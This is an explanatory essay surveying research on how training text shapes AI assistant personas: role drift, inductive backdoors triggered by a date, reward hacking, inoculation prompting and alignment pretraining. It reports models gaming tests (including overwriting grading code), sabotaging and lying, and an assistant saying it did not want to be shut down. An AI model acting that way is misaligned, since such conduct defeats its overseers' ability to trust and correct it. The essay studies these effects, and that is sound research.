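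Some of the Assistant's character seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues steered base models' activations along the direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other roles, then asked the models to complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists, consultants and similar professionals, and in sentences about personality the speakers became friendlier and kinder. So the Assistant may derive more from the advisers in the training text than from the average person in it. Advisers are also a selected group, but writers quote them for their usefulness, which isn't why conquerors appear in books.

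An assistant can drift away from this position. In simulated conversations, it stayed close when the user wanted help with code, and moved away when the user described emotional problems or pressed it about its own nature. In a separate test, the further role-play moved a model from the Assistant, the more likely it was to answer harmful questions (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). A model that drifts can take on another character, and the prompt strongly influences which one. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers.

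### Harmless facts about Hitler

Fine-tuning a model on biographical details can make it take on a particular person's persona. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 short questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's life. Each fact was harmless, and none, such as a taste for Wagner's music, identified him by itself. After fine-tuning on these answers, the model took on Hitler's persona and gave malicious answers on other subjects. It had apparently associated the facts with Hitler and adopted his other traits, including his views.

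This is the closest experiment so far to training an assistant on a conqueror's life, but the training data presented the facts as the Assistant's own answers to questions about itself. Biographies of Hitler describe someone else, and models trained on many of them do not normally behave like him. The result shows that a model learns which tastes, experiences and aims go together. A developer who gave an assistant a famous founder's habits and background to make it sound decisive might also give it some of the founder's ruthlessness.

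Betley and colleagues produced a similar effect with a fictional character. They trained a model on the good aims of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous aims the Terminator has in that film. A model trained on a reformed character may therefore still be able to act like the unreformed one, and a small clue such as a date can trigger the change.

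A model can take on a persona without changing much else. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that speaks as Darwin comes to treat Darwin's mistakes as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 figures and general types from the past. The model then identified itself as the right character 98% of the time. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, the score for the false beliefs of each figure's time rose by only 0.05. When someone challenged these beliefs, the model defended them in 14% of cases.

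Narrow training that makes a model broadly malicious had a deeper effect. It shifted the probe's score for false statements about historical evil, such as denials of atrocities, by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. A longer form of character training, which starts from a written account of the figure's outlook, shifted the probe's score by only 0.12, but the model defended its character's beliefs 62% of the time.

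This partly supports Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress, since a model can play a figure convincingly while its beliefs about the world hardly change. But the probe measured beliefs about facts. An assistant could correctly believe that light travels without an ether and still pursue Napoleon's aims. Sturgeon and colleagues did not test what their models would do with power.

### The distance from ordinary pretraining

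The stories that changed assistants most are far less varied than real books about ambitious people. Language models wrote these stories, which have hardly any plot and repeatedly show the same kind of character with the same trait. In the university experiment, each story mentions an object such as a cup or a diploma five to eight times.

The timing also differs. The 8,000 stories about bees and crows total about 5.5 million tokens, roughly a four-millionth of the *K2-Horizon* pretraining mix, but the model trained on them last, with no other text mixed in. That team's trouble with a folder called "workspace" had already shown how strongly late, consistent text can affect a model. Later training can also reverse such effects quickly. Wang and colleagues used only 120 examples of secure code to remove the malicious behavior caused by training on insecure code.

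The *Story Imprinting* team tested the effect of diluting the stories with other text. Mixed with ordinary chat data, the stories still passed on simple habits. But when the team trained the base model on a mixture more like pretraining text, the characters' quirks passed on much more weakly. The second result is probably the best available guide to how novels affect models in pretraining, and it suggests a much smaller effect than the paper's main results.

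Small effects could still add up over trillions of tokens, and some may occur only if the relevant text appears early in training. Minder and colleagues found that adding comments about values throughout pretraining changed a small model's choices in moral dilemmas, while adding the same comments only at the end did not. Fine-tuning experiments could therefore overstate how easily a model picks up a quirk and understate how deeply pretraining on many books about conquerors shapes its values.

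In one of the few studies of real pretraining, Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated which documents had most influenced an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. That person is not an adviser and does not want power, and resembles the assistant mainly in that both might cease to exist. Similar situations may therefore matter as much as similar personalities. If so, stories about ambition would influence an assistant more when it is running a company than when it is answering questions about spreadsheets.

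The story experiments, however, tested assistants only in short conversations and simple choices. None gave a fine-tuned model a long project with money, tools and rivals, where an obsessive hero's habits would have the most opportunity to appear.

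## Experiments on whether a warning reduces imitation

The story experiments varied which characters had a habit and how many stories showed it, but not what the narrator thought of it. Most novelists make their opinion of power-seekers clear, and in the British novels it was usually unfavourable. A model trained on such books might learn that ruthless ambition is something to avoid, or it might learn the conduct in detail but not the condemnation. Psychologists began testing the same two possibilities on children in the 1960s.

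### Learning an act and performing it

In a 1965 experiment, the psychologist Albert Bandura showed 66 nursery school children a short film of a man attacking an inflatable doll in unusual ways, such as hitting it with a mallet while shouting "sockeroo". For some children, the film ended with another adult giving the man sweets and praise. Others saw the adult scold and spank him, and the rest saw no consequences. Each child then spent ten minutes in a room with a similar doll and other toys.

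Children who had seen the man punished copied fewer of his actions. Those who saw him rewarded with praise copied him about as much as those who saw no consequences. Bandura then offered every child stickers and fruit juice for each action they could reproduce, and the differences between the groups disappeared. Seeing the man punished had made children less willing to perform the actions, but they had learned them just as well as the other children.

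Pretraining resembles the offer of stickers in that it rewards a model for learning a villain's conduct. The model lowers its loss by predicting the villain's next move correctly, whether or not the narrator condemns it. If condemnation has an effect, it must be on when the model later uses what it has learned.

Rosekrans and Hartup (1967) also found that children imitated an aggressive adult less when someone consistently punished the adult. A mixture of reward and punishment had an intermediate effect, which may be relevant to biographies that admire a general's victories but deplore the casualties. Both experiments tested children within minutes of seeing the adult, with toys that were safe to hit, so they don't show that the effect of a warning lasts or that it would stop a child from hitting a person.

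### Warnings that don't work

Kang Lee and colleagues (2014) tested whether classic moral stories make children more honest, in a study of 268 children aged three to seven. An experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy, left the room, came back, read the child a story, and asked whether the child had peeked.

Children who heard "Pinocchio" or "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which liars suffer for their lies, were no more likely to confess than children who heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which isn't about lying. Children were significantly more likely to confess after hearing the legend of George Washington, whose father praises him for admitting that he damaged a cherry tree. When the researchers rewrote this story to stress the bad consequences of lying, it no longer had this effect. The praise for honesty therefore seems to have made the difference, although an independent replication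 would make this more certain.

Bandura's punishment scene did reduce imitation, perhaps because the children had just learned some odd acts and could easily leave them alone. The children in Lee's study already knew how to lie, and those who had peeked had something to hide. A story about punishment may only have reminded them that adults punish children.

Adults can also miss a warning. Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* (1989) about his time as a bond salesman at Salomon Brothers, and hoped it would put bright students off Wall Street. In a 2008 article, he recalled that students at Ohio State University instead read it as a manual and wrote to ask him for more tips. The letters are a biased sample, since students whom the book put off banking had no reason to ask him for advice. But they show that readers can learn the methods in a cautionary book while ignoring its warning.

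### Labels that mark a text as false

Even a blunt warning can fail to stop a language model from absorbing a false claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The model then used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Next, the researchers added a notice to the top of every document explaining that the text was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false.

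The notice weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity. For more plausible claims it made little or no difference, even when a longer version pointed out which parts were false. The model could understand the notice, since it readily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy.

Mayne and colleagues (2026) call this problem negation neglect. It also affects fiction. Models fine-tuned on documents labeled as fictional both before and after the text may correctly describe the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

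The form of the warning matters, though. A small experiment in *gabeorosan's Shortform*, on LessWrong, found that models mostly ignored a flat statement that a document was false, but believed its claims significantly less if the prompt attributed the document to a known fiction writer or quoted a credible expert who denied the claims. Gabeorosan guesses that models handle these framings better because they are closer to what real documents contain. If so, a novel with a famous author's name on the cover may be safer than an anonymous story with a disclaimer. But Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in a document had no strong effect on belief, so it isn't clear which sources make a difference.

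A moral judgement also differs from a denial. A historian who condemns a massacre accepts that it happened, and a model that learned this from the historian's book would be correct. Negation neglect therefore shows that a model can fail to learn a comment attached to a text, but not that it will fail to learn a moral comment or will imitate the conduct described.

One version of the experiment completely prevented the false belief. Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with conversations and added an instruction telling the model to pretend to believe the facts even though they were false. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer expressed the belief. They suggest that the training had changed a role the model was playing without changing its usual truthful character. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents, so it may also be less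 effective for novels, which models are trained on as documents.

### Documents about a model that cheats

In reinforcement learning, a model can "reward hack", or earn a high score by a method that violates the intent of the task. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about reward hacking makes it reward hack, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained several of Anthropic's models on one of two sets of synthetic documents. One set describes Claude as cheating whenever it can, and the other describes it as never cheating. Both discuss reward hacking at length but contain no examples of it.

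| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude always cheats" | After "Claude never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest in one series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

For the largest model, the documents about a cheating Claude nearly doubled the share of test responses that hacked the reward, while those about an honest Claude cut it by a quarter. Mentioning reward hacking therefore didn't automatically increase it, which it would have done if models responded only to a text's topic.

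But the documents about an honest Claude had the unwanted effect of making the largest model reason more often about maximizing its reward. It did so in 0.5% of its responses before the training, 2.2% after training on these documents, and 7.3% after training on those about a cheating Claude. Hu and colleagues trace the smaller rise to documents that were meant to discourage cheating but argue that following the user's wishes is the best way to maximize reward. A novel that shows a merchant growing rich through honesty could likewise make wealth seem more important.

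The two sets of documents differ in what Claude does, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of approval or disapproval. A pure test would describe the same cheating in both sets and change only the comments on it. The experiment also used a very large amount of text, about 92 million tokens of one kind of document and 150 million of the other, all at the end of pretraining.

Realistic post-training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's work, and left small traces of the others. Hu and colleagues also trained models to be helpful, which suppressed reasoning about reward, and then trained them in an environment that rewarded hacking. The models that had earlier been trained on text about Claude cheating returned to such reasoning far more than the others did. As with Bandura's children, rewards brought out something the models had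 retained but stopped showing.

### Permission to misbehave

Some of the strongest results come from "inoculation prompting". Developers who have to train a model on bad examples add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove it after training. The examples stay the same, so any difference in the result comes from the instruction.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When later prompted without the instruction, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. They also tested training on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in general. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples prevented almost all of the wider malice, though the model still learned to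 write insecure code. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such effect.

The training loss suggests how this could work. If a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, its loss on that token is $-\log p$. The network computes $p$ from a score $z$, and the strength with which training pushes that score upwards is

$$-\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

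Suppose a model would normally give a spiteful word a probability of 0.02. Training on that word then pushes its probability up with a strength of 0.98. If an instruction to be spiteful has already raised the probability to 0.7, the strength is only 0.3. Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

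A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found supporting evidence in four settings, including code that cheats on tests and abusive replies on Reddit. In four of the five cases checked, the instructions that drew out the most bad behaviour before training also tended to protect best against it afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. When the researchers tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

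By this reasoning, a novel's genre may reduce imitation more than its moral does. A reader of a revenge tragedy expects murders, so each one is less surprising and a model has less to learn from it about people in general. Condemnation in the last chapter can't make the crimes less surprising, because the model has to predict them first. However, the longer notice that Slocum and colleagues used came before the false claims and summarised them, which should also have made them less surprising. The model still treated most of them as true, so surprise is probably only part of the explanation.

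Inoculation also works when a model discovers the bad behaviour for itself. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports that Anthropic changed one line of the instructions to present reward hacking as acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but the change reduced its wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that prohibiting hacking had the opposite effect. A model that cheats with permission learns to follow a lenient rule rather than to break a strict one.

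Anthropic's proposed explanation, like Marks and colleagues' account of insecure code, is that pretraining links cheating with other bad traits, so rewarding cheating strengthens the others too. If this is right, the more consistently moral stories portray ambitious people as cruel and dishonest, the more tightly a model will connect those traits with ambition. This is useful as long as the assistant stays unambitious. But if developers later reward it for pursuing a goal no matter the consequences, it could become crueller and more dishonest than if it had read more about ambitious people who were kind.

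Inoculation leaves a model able to misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a version that uses an invented word, associated with a kind of quarantine, to mark where bad behaviour belongs. The trained model had a misalignment score of 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, 0.43 with prompts that suggested a simulation, and 0.51 with a quarantine cue. Even instructions that negated the original instruction often brought the behaviour back. An inoculated model could likewise become ruthless again in a real crisis that reads like a thriller.

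### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Learning about bad conduct can also help a model avoid it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on ordinary web text with different amounts of text added from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They then compared ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. The table gives toxicity on one of their two tests, on a scale from 0 to 100.

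| Method of correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic at first but much easier to correct. This benefit was greatest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, and it shrank at higher shares. Strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering had very little effect on this.

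Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores ideas. A network has to represent more features than it has separate directions for, so the directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

which is 0 if the direction is fully separate from all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a tiny test network, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. A model with a more distinct idea of toxicity can give it up without losing much else.

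The benefit depended on developers intervening later, not on condemnation, since nobody had added warnings to the 4chan text. The same may hold for ambition, in which case removing every tyrant from the training text might leave a model unable to recognise tyranny in its own plans. But toxicity is mostly a matter of tone, and a classifier can detect it in a sentence. Power-seeking can be harder to detect, because an assistant can pursue power politely for a long time.

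The study also compared these results with those of an older method, in which developers label text as toxic or non-toxic during pretraining and then ask the model for non-toxic text. This reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on the test above, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on the other. The label worked partly because developers used it again when they asked the model to write, whereas the notices that Slocum and colleagues put on false documents were not used again.

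### Good and bad examples in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI systems in models' pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable values) on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, roughly 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems that either behave well under pressure or deceive people and seize power. They then had each model choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, and the last column gives the results when the model was also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

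| Text about AI systems | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 9% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than removing text about AI. This resembles Lee's finding that praise for honesty worked better than a warning about lies. Many of the good examples describe an AI system that considers the bad action and explains why it rejects it, so a model that never read about such choices had less to learn from.

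The results for bad examples conflict. Adding them throughout pretraining made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training it behaved better than one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think this may be because bad behaviour learned early is easier for post-training to target, as with the 4chan text. But when the bad examples came at the end of pretraining, the harm remained after post-training. The team had the resources for only one run of each kind and found some of the changes during training hard to explain, so the results are too uncertain to justify recommending stories about evil machines as a safety measure.

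The team also rewrote old novels to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, who travels with Huckleberry Finn, for instance. These stories reduced bad choices much less than the plainly descriptive synthetic documents did, perhaps because most of a novel is about other characters and scenery. The comparison also favored the synthetic documents, because the team based them on the same scenarios as the main test. But good examples still reduced bad choices from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions that had no matching documents.

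These experiments concern AI characters, so they apply to conquerors only by analogy. Assistants take more from characters who resemble them, so the same amount of text about human tyrants or saints would probably have a weaker effect than text about AI systems. In 2026, Kutasov and colleagues and a separate team led by Li also experimented with adding descriptions of good conduct to training, but again mainly to shape how an AI assistant behaves.

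### Whose judgement the model learns

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closest to adding a moral judgement to existing text about people. Minder and colleagues kept harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens, in their training data and inserted a short comment into each one. They also inserted comments into an equal amount of harmless text. Another model wrote the comments in the first person, based on a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens. A special marker before each comment linked it to the future assistant.

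The model trained with these comments throughout pretraining chose risky actions in moral dilemmas less often than models trained without them, including one whose training data the team had stripped of harmful documents. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the models without comments ranked learning and creativity higher. The advantage of starting early, rather than adding the comments only at the end, grew with scale, from about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points for one with 3 billion parameters and five times as much training text.

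So condemnation in the training text can still affect a model's behavior after pretraining. It did here because the comments came from the character that developers later turned into the assistant. When the later training didn't match that character, much of the benefit disappeared. Historians and the narrators of novels have no such connection to the assistant.

The evidence therefore favours the view that a model learns bad conduct whether or not the text condemns it. Condemnation can, however, change which characters and situations the model connects with the conduct. This is useful, but it protects an assistant only if the assistant resembles the people who disapprove more than the people they disapprove of, and only while nothing in the prompt suggests otherwise. Novels may meet the first condition better than they appear to. The characters who object to a schemer in Austen are often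 sensible, well-informed and kind, and an assistant might pick up their disapproval along with their manners.

Researchers could test whether a warning reduces imitation by writing one set of stories about a ruthless founder and changing only the reactions. In one version a helpful colleague objects, in another the narrator does, and in a third everyone admires the founder's success. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for human characters.
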